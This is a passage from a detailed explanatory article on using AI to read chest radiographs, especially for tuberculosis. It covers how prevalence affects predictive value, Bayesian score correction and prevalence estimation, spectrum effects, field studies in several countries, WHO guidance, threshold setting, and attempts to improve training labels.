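An alert that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. If the clinic did a sputum test on everyone with an alert, it would do 12 tests for each case it found, compared with 100 if it tested all its patients. Testing only those with an alert would miss one case in ten. But if the clinic started months of treatment for everyone with an alert, without testing them first, 11 of every 12 people treated would not have the disease.

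Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on real endoscopy images in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. Eleven teams built models to find early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which acid reflux has altered the lining of the gullet. The winning model had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold that caught 90% of the lesions, 32% of its alerts were correct on the full test set, where about 12% of the images showed a lesion. When the organisers resampled the images to give one lesion for every 100 normal images, 3.5% of its alerts were correct. A PPV of 32% implies a false alarm rate of about 27%, and the formula then gives a PPV of 3.3% at the lower prevalence. The change in prevalence therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop.

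### Correcting the scores

A model's scores also depend on the prevalence in its training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image shows a disease are the prior odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, multiplied by how much more often such an image occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. If only the prevalence changes, the second factor stays the same. To convert a score $p$ learned at prevalence $\pi$ into a score $p'$ for prevalence $\pi'$, one multiplies its odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

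$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.50 has odds of 1. Moving from 20% to 1% prevalence changes the prior odds from 1/4 to 1/99, which multiplies the score's odds by about 0.04 and lowers the score to about 0.04. The correction raises scores when prevalence is higher. If a tuberculosis model trained where 1% of patients have the disease gives an image 0.04, the same image should score about 0.50 in a clinic where 20% of patients have it. Without the correction, that clinic would miss people who have about a 50% chance of having tuberculosis.

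The correction keeps the images in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC or the predictive value at a given sensitivity. The winning team in the endoscopy competition had already recalibrated its scores for the expected 1:100 ratio, and 96% of its alerts at that ratio were still wrong. The correction does give a clinic a score it can read as a probability and use to set a threshold.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a version of this correction on 30 medical image tasks, including some with X-rays. They tuned each model on balanced data and tested it on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without correction, greater imbalance made the scores less reliable as probabilities, and the thresholds tuned on balanced data were no longer the best. Their correction,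 which used only an estimate of the new prevalence, kept the calibration error close to zero and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

Godau and colleagues made each new test set by drawing images from the same source in different proportions. This guarantees that only the prevalence changes, which is the correction's main assumption. The experiment therefore shows that the correction works when that assumption holds, but not how often it holds between two hospitals.

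### Estimating prevalence without labels

A clinic often doesn't know its prevalence. A national tuberculosis rate describes the whole population, while most people who get a chest X-ray have a cough. But the clinic can run the model on its unlabelled radiographs and estimate its prevalence from the results.

The simplest method uses the share of images that trigger an alert, $a$. Since $a = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$,

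$$\pi = \frac{a - (1-Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

At the rural clinic, 108 of 1,000 images trigger an alert, which gives an estimated prevalence of $(0.108 - 0.10)/0.80$, or 1%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended this method to many classes and proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow. Its example is a pneumonia model that normally flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays but flags 5% during one week in January.

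Estimating the prevalence at a new site with a model requires three assumptions. Images of each class must look the same at the training site and the new site. The model must be able to tell the classes apart, because otherwise the denominator in the estimate is zero. Every class at the new site must also have appeared in the training data, so a model trained without a tuberculosis label can't be used to estimate the prevalence of tuberculosis.

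Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), used the scores themselves instead of counting alerts. Their procedure starts from the training prevalence and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every score for the current estimate of the prevalence.
2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.

Suppose the model learned at the specialist hospital to give a score of 0.69 to every image that triggers an alert and 0.03 to every other image, matching the share of each group that has the disease there. On the clinic's 1,000 images, the estimated prevalence falls from 20% to 9.9%, then 6.4%, then 4.8%, and eventually settles at 1%. This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, in which each round moves the estimate to a prevalence that makes the observed scores more probable.

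Saerens and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with equal numbers of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases. When one class made up 10% of cases, the average estimate of its share was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the method based on counting decisions. Although the EM estimate was almost 50% too high, correcting with it raised the share of cases classified correctly from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true prevalence. They tested no prevalence below 10%, where a similar absolute error would matter much more.

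The method also requires scores that are accurate probabilities at the original hospital, and neural networks' scores often aren't. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore recommends calibrating the scores on held-out data from the original site before running EM. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), a newer method did better than EM, but the test images were handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. For medical images, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports accurate and reliable estimates across 30 tasks.

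At low prevalence, small errors in the assumed specificity have large effects on the estimated prevalence. If the model's specificity at the rural clinic were 92% instead of the assumed 90%, it would flag 88 patients, and the alert-counting formula would give a prevalence of −1.5%.

### When more than the prevalence changes

A new scanner can shift a model's scores in much the same way as an outbreak of disease. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when the scanner caused the shift may badly damage the scores' calibration. Their method first estimates the new prevalence and resamples the original hospital's images to match it. It then compares the feature vectors of the resampled images with those of the new images, using a network trained without disease labels. If no significant difference remains, the cause was prevalence; otherwise, the images themselves have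 changed. They tested this on chest X-rays by varying the share of pneumonia, the mix of men and women and, for PadChest, the scanner. Comparing the model's outputs alone detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the mix of men and women, so the feature vectors were essential.

Such tests cannot detect a change in what a label means, because the images and scores stay the same. In the earlier example, hospital A reported minor atelectasis in 160 of 200 ambiguous images, and hospital B reported it in 40 of the same images. The scores from A's model average 16% at both hospitals, so EM would make no correction. Even if B supplied its true reporting rate of 4%, the formula would turn A's score of 0.80 for these images into 0.47, although B's radiologists report atelectasis in only 20% of them. The formula assumes that labelled cases have become rarer without changing in appearance, but here the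 labelling rule has changed.

Differences between patient groups cause two other failures. At a specialist hospital, many people with tuberculosis have advanced disease, with cavities that are easy to see. At a screening clinic, more of the cases are early, and the model may miss them. If sensitivity at the rural clinic were 70%, the model would miss three of the ten cases instead of one. The same problem appeared in the endoscopy competition, where every team's model detected the advanced lesions in the examples shown, but most performed poorly on the very subtle ones.

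The people without tuberculosis may differ too. If illnesses that resemble it lowered the specificity to 80%, the clinic would have 198 false alerts instead of 99, and only 4% of its alerts would be correct. With 207 alerts in 1,000 patients, the formula would also estimate the prevalence at 13% instead of the true 1%, and the clinic would use that wrong estimate to adjust its scores.

Medical researchers call this variation in a test's performance the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that studies often include too narrow a range of people with and without a disease. Most diseases range from barely present to obvious, and most test errors occur near the cut-off.

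Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study takes its infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and its controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. A study in the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, the positive predictive value is 78% using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. Both calculations already use the correct prevalence, so correcting for prevalence can't remove the difference.

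*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of 13 tests in patients before and after referral to a specialist and found no universal pattern. A clinic therefore can't reliably allow in advance for the lower sensitivity and higher specificity that Usher-Smith and colleagues expect when a test moves to a population with less disease. The only imaging test, ultrasound for sinusitis, had sensitivity 22 percentage points lower and specificity 7 points lower in patients who had not been referred. The operators' skill may explain part of these differences.

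A threshold chosen at one site does not reliably predict sensitivity at another, as Akhtar and colleagues found for tuberculosis. To measure the AI's sensitivity and specificity on its own patients, a clinic needs some whose diagnoses it has confirmed independently, for example with sputum tests.

### Findings that change treatment

Whether 99 false alerts are too many depends on the harm they do compared with the harm of a missed case. Varoquaux and Cheplygina argue that the health benefit of detecting a condition should determine this trade-off. Godau and colleagues recommend a measure, expected cost, that can include it. For one finding it is

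$$EC = \pi\,(1-Se)\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)\,c_{\text{false}}$$

where $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{false}}$ are the costs of a missed case and a false alert. Their experiments gave all errors the same cost, which makes little sense for a rare disease. At the rural clinic, the model makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients, while a program that never raised an alert would make only ten. The model is the better choice only if a missed case is more than 11 times as bad as a false alert. For untreated tuberculosis against an unnecessary sputum test, that seems a reasonable judgement.

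The harms of a false alert, $c_{\text{false}}$, and a missed case, $c_{\text{miss}}$, also determine the threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, the best rule is to raise an alert when the score exceeds $c_{\text{false}}/(c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}})$. If a missed case is 30 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is about 0.03, so the image whose score fell from 0.50 to 0.04 should still trigger an alert.

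The harm from missing a finding depends on what the finding is and where the patient is seen. If detecting it would not change the patient's treatment, missing it does no harm, and even a model that detects it perfectly has no clinical value. For instance, "Support devices" is a very common label in CheXpert, but the staff who inserted a tube or pacemaker already know it is there. A misplaced tube can require urgent action on a hospital ward, but the label doesn't record position, and few patients who walk into a rural clinic have a tube.

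Suppose 120 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have an enlarged heart, but knowing this changes treatment for only two of them, because the others already take the right medicines or the clinic has nothing more to offer. Ten patients have tuberculosis, and a diagnosis changes treatment for nine. A perfect detector of enlarged hearts would help at most two people, while a tuberculosis model with a sensitivity of 70% would help about six. An AUROC averaged over all labels gives the two findings equal weight, and the model that was better at detecting enlarged hearts would score higher.

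Choosing the weights requires data that most chest X-ray datasets lack. Collab-CXR records which findings its radiologists would act on, but those radiologists were judging Stanford cases. A clinic without a CT scanner or a cardiologist would have to count how often each finding changes what its own doctors do.

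## Studies in working clinics

Most of the software that clinics use is commercial, and its makers trained it largely on private data, so outsiders can seldom check whose reports or readings supplied the labels. Studies of these products therefore test how well chest X-ray models transfer in general, and give only indirect evidence about the public datasets. But many of these studies use the patients who actually come to the clinic, so researchers can check whether the software's findings were the ones the clinic needed.

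### Four products in Danish hospitals

In a 2023 study, Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen ran four commercial AI products on the chest radiographs of 2,040 consecutive adult patients at four Danish hospitals, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news item *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*. The products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, SmartUrgencies, ChestEye and AI-Rad Companion, according to the trade journal Diagnostic Imaging. Two thoracic radiologists, or three if the first two disagreed, set the reference labels with access to all of a patient's earlier and later scans. The radiographs date from January 2020 and newer versions of the software have since come out, so the results are for an earlier generation. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the four products.

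| Finding | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity, normal image or one finding | Specificity, four or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 0.83–0.88 | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.89–0.97 | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.94–0.97 | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

"Airspace disease" covers anything that fills the air spaces of the lung. The products rarely flagged it wrongly on simple images, but when an image had four or more findings and no airspace disease, they wrongly flagged it 31% to 73% of the time. The median patient was 72, and complex images are common at that age. Between 40% and 50% of the alerts for airspace disease were correct. For pneumothorax, 56% to 86% of the alerts were correct, compared with 96% of the diagnoses in the radiologists' reports.

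All four products mistook scarring in both lungs of a 71-year-old man for airspace disease, and a fold of skin for a pneumothorax. Akhtar and colleagues found the same weakness in vision-language models, which separated tuberculosis from healthy lungs much better than from other lung disease. The four products also missed subtle disease, detecting only 33% to 61% of vague airspace opacities.

The radiologists also had the patients' histories and earlier images, while the products analyzed only a single examination. Better training labels alone might therefore not remove all the false alarms.

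### One product in Germany and Zambia

*Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) tested InferRead DR Chest, a Chinese product, on 1,506 patients at the university hospital in Greifswald, Germany. Its maker had trained it to detect 17 abnormalities, using more than 20,000 annotated images for each. The study compared the software's output with the hospital's reports on four findings. When they disagreed, two chest radiologists reviewed the case, knowing what the software had marked. The last two columns below were calculated from the paper's counts.

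| Finding | Positive, software | Positive, radiologists after review | Software's positives that the radiologists accepted | Radiologists' positives that the software found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 422 | 179 | 39% | 93% |
| Fracture | 272 | 98 | 31% | 85% |
| Nodule | 249 | 84 | 31% | 90% |
| Pleural effusion | 173 | 310 | 97% | 54% |

For three of the findings, the software raised two or three alerts for each one that the radiologists accepted. Its alerts for effusion were almost always correct, but it missed nearly half the cases. A lower threshold might have caught more of them. The radiologists also counted effusions visible only in the side view, where small amounts of fluid are easier to see, so their definition of effusion may have differed from the software's.

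The figures in the last column are probably too favourable. Nobody rechecked images on which the report and the software agreed, so a fracture that both missed counts as absent. The study also excluded 761 of the 2,267 patients it first identified, some because they were lying down for the radiograph, and patients who have to lie down are often the sickest.

*Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) tested the same product for tuberculosis, which is seldom a concern in Greifswald. The study used stored radiographs of 1,890 people from a screening programme, 92% of whom had at least one symptom of the disease. Laboratory sputum tests had found tuberculosis in 289 of them (15%). The product's AUROC was 0.81, while two others, CAD4TB and qXR, had reached at least 0.85 in the same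 population.

To detect 90% of the cases, Somwe and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave a specificity of only 39%. A clinic using that threshold would test the sputum of 65% of these patients and miss 28 of the 289 cases. It would do 4.7 tests for each case found, a modest saving over the 6.5 needed if it tested everyone. But the specificity would probably be higher in the general population, because the programme had taken sputum mainly from people with symptoms or an abnormal radiograph, and few people in the study had healthy lungs.

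### Sputum tests as the reference

In the Greifswald study, it is hard to know which readings of the effusions were correct, because the reference was another reading of the same images. Tuberculosis can be checked with a sputum test, which detects the bacterium or its DNA, so the result doesn't depend on what radiologists in Lusaka usually mention in their reports. This makes tuberculosis the best finding for comparing software between countries.

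The choice of reference standard can reverse a study's conclusion about an AI product. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* compared a Chinese product with the original radiology reports of 93,319 patients at county and township clinics around the city of Yichang. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of the patients. The software flagged 229 of these patients, and the radiologists had identified 70. If the researchers had used the reports as the reference standard, at least 159 of the software's correct alerts would have counted as false alarms, and a model trained on those reports would have learned to miss most of the tuberculosis cases.

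Sputum tests miss some cases, and some people can't cough up a sample. Programmes also tend to test only people with symptoms or a suspicious radiograph, so nobody knows how many cases the software missed among the rest. But most other findings have no comparable test. No laboratory test can determine whether a radiograph shows atelectasis, for example, and many clinics don't have access to CT, the nearest equivalent.

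### What the World Health Organization recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO) first endorsed this kind of software in March 2021. Its conditional recommendation, which remains in force, allows programmes to use the software in place of human readers to look for tuberculosis in people aged 15 or over (WHO, 2021). WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives the reasoning of an expert group that reviewed independent evaluations of three products, each with its threshold set to detect 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases. The accuracy of both the software and human readers varied widely between settings, and their ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between them. The group also noted that many places have no radiologist, so the software would often replace a general doctor, who may read radiographs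 less well than the experts in those evaluations.

In June 2025, WHO approved six TB detection software products after a new independent evaluation, according to the European AIDS Treatment Group's notice *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Anyone who screens positive should still have a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

The coughing man's clinic could use such a product today, and it would give his doctor the result she most needs. It would be less useful if he had something other than tuberculosis. WHO's experts listed the software's inability to detect other lung disease as a drawback, and they had no data on how well it distinguished one disease from another. Some products now report other findings too, but WHO's recommendation covers only tuberculosis.

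### Why programmes set their own thresholds

WHO distinguishes screening, which seeks out people who haven't asked for care, from triage of patients who come to a clinic feeling ill. Tuberculosis typically affects fewer than 5% of people screened and 10% to 20% of those triaged, and screening tends to find earlier cases, so one threshold may not suit both groups.

Field studies bear this out. The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second.

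| Place and product | People | At the maker's threshold | At a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, CAD4TB 7 | 1,439 from community screening | 62%, 90% (at 50 of 100) | 90%, 45% (at 5) |
| Uganda, qXR 3.2 | 52,835 from community screening | 79%, 95% (at 0.5 of 1) | 90%, 84% (at 0.1) |
| Mozambique, qXR 4.0 | 238 patients with advanced HIV | 50%, 92% (at 0.5 of 1) | – |

*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled five South African screening studies and compared 501 people who had tuberculosis with 938 who did not. The software had an AUROC of 0.83, but at the manufacturer's threshold of 50 it missed 190 of the 501 cases. More than half of the people with tuberculosis had no symptoms, so many probably had only slight changes on their radiographs.

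Scott and colleagues also calculated what each threshold would mean for 10,000 people, 100 of them with tuberculosis, if everyone who scored above it had a rapid sputum test called Xpert Ultra.

| Who has a sputum test | Tests | Cases found | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | $4,698 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 5,545 | 59 | $3,745 |
| Scores of 24 or more | 2,987 | 50 | $2,940 |
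| Scores of 50 or more | 1,082 | 40 | $2,207 |

Even testing everyone finds only 65 of the 100, because the sputum test misses the rest. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 5 finds 19 more cases but requires 4,463 more tests, or about 235 for each extra case. A programme might think that worthwhile if it has the spare laboratory capacity to do the tests. The calculation leaves out the people whom undetected patients go on to infect, which is a reason to prefer the lower threshold.

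Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, obtained much better figures in Uganda, but these depend on an assumed tuberculosis rate among people who had no sputum test. They asked for sputum only from people who scored at least 0.1, and 83% of the 52,835 scored less. If 0.1% of that group had tuberculosis, the software found 382 cases and missed about 44, for a sensitivity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.92. If 0.3% had it, the software missed about 132, and sensitivity drops to 75% and the AUROC to 0.83. Sung and colleagues prefer the lower rate because it fits another Ugandan study, in which everyone had a sputum test.

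The high specificity in Uganda is probably partly due to who took part. Staff invited passers-by, many of whom had normal lungs, whereas most of the controls in South Africa came from groups with symptoms, risk factors or abnormal radiographs. Because both the participants and the products differed, comparing the two studies can't show that qXR is better than CAD4TB.

These results agree with the retrospective finding that thresholds often fail at a new site even when a model still ranks the images well. But the models ranked images better than the retrospective tests suggested they would. Akhtar and colleagues' tuberculosis classifier had an AUROC of only 0.63 on new datasets, even with healthy controls. The commercial products had AUROCs of 0.81 or more against sputum tests in Zambia and South Africa, where many of the controls were ill. Larger and more varied training data may explain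 the difference, but the makers keep their data private.

Software updates are another reason to check thresholds locally. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that companies regularly release new versions they say are more accurate. Scott and colleagues advise programmes to re-evaluate the threshold after each release.

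### Choosing a threshold in Manila

WHO's procedure for setting a threshold requires a research study with sputum results, which many programmes can't afford. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières was screening people from a truck in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila, and its radiologists had been sending 35% of them for a sputum test. The team ran CAD4TB on 641 of the earlier radiographs and ranked the scores. A threshold of 27 would have sent the same share for testing, but the team started with 25 to avoid missing cases.

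The site screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could take 30 referrals a day, or about 35% of them. In the first two weeks the software referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it again, to 32.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 6.2% |
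| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% |

The programme found 633 cases in this way. Matching the radiologists' referral rate made the software easier for staff to accept, but it also made the threshold depend on how cautious the radiologists were. If they had referred 20%, the team would have started with a much higher threshold. The team also can't tell how many cases this method misses, since people with low scores had a sputum test only if they had symptoms. The share of people screened who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the team last raised the threshold. The higher threshold may have missed some cases, or the truck may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis.

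### HIV, age and earlier tuberculosis

The South African study found clear differences between groups of patients:

| Group | AUROC | Compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-positive | 0.76 | HIV-negative | 0.85 |
| Over 55 | 0.76 | 55 or younger | 0.85 |
| Earlier tuberculosis | 0.77 | No earlier tuberculosis | 0.84 |
| No symptoms | 0.79 | Symptoms | 0.85 |

In Zambia, too, the AUROC was lower for people who had had tuberculosis before (0.71) and for those aged 55 or over (0.74). Earlier tuberculosis leaves scars, and the software evidently had trouble telling them from active disease. At the threshold of 0.12, it detected about 90% of cases in people with and without earlier tuberculosis, but specificity was 19% in the first group and 46% in the second. About four in five people who had recovered from tuberculosis would therefore have had an unnecessary test. As in Denmark, the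 false alarms came mostly from lungs that were abnormal for another reason.

One remedy is to vary the threshold between groups. Sung and colleagues estimated the score at which 2% of people in each group would have a positive sputum test. It was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 or over, who had less tuberculosis and more of other lung conditions. A single threshold therefore treats people with very different risks alike. However, using separate thresholds raised sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, at the same specificity.

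The radiograph itself may limit how well AI can detect tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV. Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, studied a specialist clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, where doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 116 of 238 patients with advanced HIV. At the maker's threshold, which the national programme had adopted, qXR flagged only 58 of the 116. Of the 143 patients whose radiographs qXR rated as normal, 43 had a tuberculosis diagnosis.

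Most of these diagnoses were based on the doctors' judgement, which can be wrong. Laboratory tests had confirmed 24 of them, and the software flagged 13 of those, or 54%, so misdiagnosis doesn't seem to explain the low sensitivity. In patients with severe immune damage, tuberculosis can leave the lungs looking entirely normal. The clinic needed a test that could rule the disease out, which this software couldn't do. Its alerts were still informative, since 85% were correct, though this was partly because about half of the patients had tuberculosis.

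The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute's *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool* (2026) reports that screening helped to detect tuberculosis in people without typical symptoms in a community trial the institute led in Lesotho and South Africa. The lower AUROC in Scott and colleagues' symptom-free group doesn't contradict this, because a programme that asked only about symptoms would have missed every case in people without symptoms.

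### Children

WHO does not yet recommend tuberculosis software for anyone under 15, and the studies in Zambia, South Africa, Uganda and Manila all had a minimum age of 15. According to Scott and colleagues, 5% to 10% of the world's tuberculosis occurs in children and young adolescents.

Young children with tuberculosis more often have swollen lymph nodes than the cavities typical of adults, so adult training data contains few examples of the signs a model would need to detect in children. Tuberculosis is also harder to confirm in children. Many can't cough up sputum, and when they can, it often contains too few bacteria for a positive test. Researchers then have to rely on doctors' diagnoses, which may depend partly on the radiograph.

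*Computer-aided detection for radiological disease severity classification on chest radiograph in children* (Palmer, Derks and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower task, grading how severe the disease is in children who have it. That could help doctors after a diagnosis, but it wouldn't help a clinic decide which coughing children to test. A clinic that used an adult product on children would have almost no evidence to rely on.

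### Lung cancer

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, December 2026) describes the largest of these studies. Its primary source is abstract 144RO, which Daniel Kvak, chief technology officer of the Czech company Carebot, presented at a congress of the European Society for Medical Oncology. Software analysed 494,688 routine radiographs from 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania, whatever the reason for the examination. Radiologists reviewed the images, an outside panel further reviewed those the software had flagged, and 4,288 examinations led to follow-up. CT scans, biopsies and other tests then identified 209 previously unknown cancers.

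That is one cancer per 2,367 radiographs and one per 21 examinations followed up. Radiologists had already set aside the less convincing alerts, so the second figure isn't the software's own predictive value. Radiologists would also have noticed some of the 209 cancers unaided, but there is no way to tell how many without a comparison group.

Kvak also reported that 44% of patients with a first diagnosis of lung cancer had stage I to III disease, compared with 29% of those whose cancer was already known or treated. This is weak evidence of earlier detection, since cancer that doctors have already treated has had more time to spread. A fairer comparison would be with new patients at similar hospitals that didn't use the software. The more persuasive result is that 45.5% of the patients with usable data were outside the Czech screening programme's age range of 55 to 75.

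These hospitals could act on nodule alerts because they had CT scanners and cancer specialists. A rural clinic without them would gain less from the alerts and might have to send many people on a long journey for a scan that found nothing.

This research covers Latin America poorly. Govindarajan, Gonuguntla and colleagues tested a cancer risk score for lung nodules. Their team included a doctor from Torreón in Mexico, others in Turkey, India, Egypt and Indonesia, and employees of the score's maker and of the drug company AstraZeneca. The study did not measure how well such software detects the infections that are common in Latin America.

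*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in England that tested whether using AI to move abnormal radiographs to the front of the radiologists' queue would speed up diagnosis. It did not, which shows that a useful finding may still not change what happens to patients. The trial covered 93,326 radiographs requested by family doctors, according to *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, a notice from the participating Birmingham hospitals (UHB). The software was qXR 4.0, the same version as in Maputo, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*.

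Radiologists reported sooner, but patients didn't get a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis any faster. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) reports that the median time to CT was 53 days with and without prioritisation, and that the stage at diagnosis was similar. Most of the delay evidently came after the radiologist's report, so faster reading could do little to shorten it. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using software to reorder the queue in this setting. Their trial didn't test the use that Kvak described, in which the software prompts a second look at radiographs taken for other reasons.

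## Trials of remedies

The clinics in these field studies mostly adjusted the threshold of a finished product, which changes how often a model raises an alert but not what it has learned to detect. Developers have tried to improve the models by relabelling training images, pooling datasets and pretraining networks without labels. A hospital can also retrain a model on its own radiographs. Most trials of these remedies score the model against the new site's existing labels, so a higher score can mean that the model detects more disease or only that it matches local labelling habits more closely.

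### Better labels

A team at the National University Hospital in Singapore trained the same three types of network on ChestX-ray14 with two sets of pneumothorax labels, according to Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time*. Software had originally labelled 5,302 images as positive, and four radiologists who relabelled the collection marked 5,138. The networks trained on the radiologists' labels had higher AUROCs on NIH images. Their advantage was clearest on 525 radiographs from an emergency department in Singapore, where the networks trained on software labels did markedly worse than on the NIH images.

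The two training sets contained nearly the same images, so the labels are the likely cause. This is more direct evidence than any comparison between datasets, although it covers only one finding and Health Imaging gives no AUROC figures. Chest drains may explain part of the result, since most of the NIH images with a software label for pneumothorax show one. If the four radiologists left images unmarked when the lung no longer looked collapsed, drains would have been a weaker cue for the networks trained on their labels. Relying on that cue would likely hurt performance in an emergency department, where few arriving patients have a drain.

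Some labels may gain little from this work. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* found a kappa of 0.94 between software labels and expert consensus on whether NIH test images were normal. Olatunji and colleagues found far more disagreement on much the same question, so agreement may depend on which images researchers choose.

Language models can now extract labels from whole reports for much less than it costs to have radiologists read the images. They should avoid errors such as labeling air under the skin as emphysema. But if a radiologist saw an enlarged heart and left it out of the report, a language model can only guess at it from the rest of the text, as the one that Jain and colleagues trained on image labels did.

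Another approach is to label the images automatically. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate auto-labeling of chest X-ray images based on quantitative similarity*, compared each new image with a reference atlas drawn from the training set of a model they had already validated. The user sets how similar an image must be before it receives a label. The method could recover findings that reports omit, but it also applies the definitions used by the atlas's readers to every dataset labeled this way.

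### Pooling datasets with different labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 images labelled for tuberculosis, 200 of them positive, and 90,000 from datasets without a tuberculosis label. Counting the missing labels as negative would teach the network that none of those 90,000 images shows tuberculosis. Networks can recognise an image's source dataset, so this one could lower its loss by giving a tuberculosis score near zero to any image that resembles the 90,000. The loss function introduced at the start avoids this by setting $m_k$ to 0 for a missing label. The tuberculosis weights then depend only on the 10,000 labelled images, while all 100,000 help to train the rest of the network.

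This doesn't help when two hospitals use the same word differently. In the earlier example, hospital A reported minor atelectasis in 80% of the ambiguous images, and hospital B reported it in 20% of the same images. If the developer pools both sets of labels and the network can't distinguish the two hospitals' images, its best score for these images is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69. If B's copies look slightly different because of its scanner, the network can give 0.8 to A's copies and 0.2 to B's, which lowers the loss to 0.50. Pooling can therefore train a network to recognise the hospital. At a third hospital, the scores would depend on which hospital's images the new ones resembled.

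In *Foundation Ark*, Ma, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept the datasets' label definitions separate by giving each dataset its own set of outputs, or head, on a shared network. Cohen and colleagues had used a similar design to compare label definitions. When Ma's team trained on a mixture of all the datasets, the network hardly converged, so they trained on one dataset after another and repeated the cycle.

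A network trained in this way can forget earlier datasets while it learns from the current one. To limit this, a second network, the teacher, keeps a running average of the first network's weights. If $\theta_S$ are the weights of the network in training and $\theta_T$ those of the teacher, the update after each dataset is

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_S$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A second term in the loss penalises the network if its feature vectors move too far from the teacher's.

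The largest of these models was trained on 704,363 radiographs from six datasets. After further training on each test dataset, it scored 95.1 out of 100 on VinDr-CXR, compared with 91.7 for a network pretrained without labels on 926,028 radiographs. It scored 99.0 against 95.8 on the Shenzhen tuberculosis collection, but the two were level on ChestX-ray14. The pretraining had already used training images and labels from all three datasets, so these weren't external tests.

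In *Ark+*, Ma, Pang and colleagues extended the method to other network designs and higher resolutions, and simulated training across hospitals that keep their data private. According to ASU News' *AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses* (2025), the team wants to help doctors even in rural places without large data resources. A doctor there would still have to choose between the model's heads. The head trained on Shenzhen images separates tuberculosis from healthy lungs, but the coughing man's doctor needs a different distinction.

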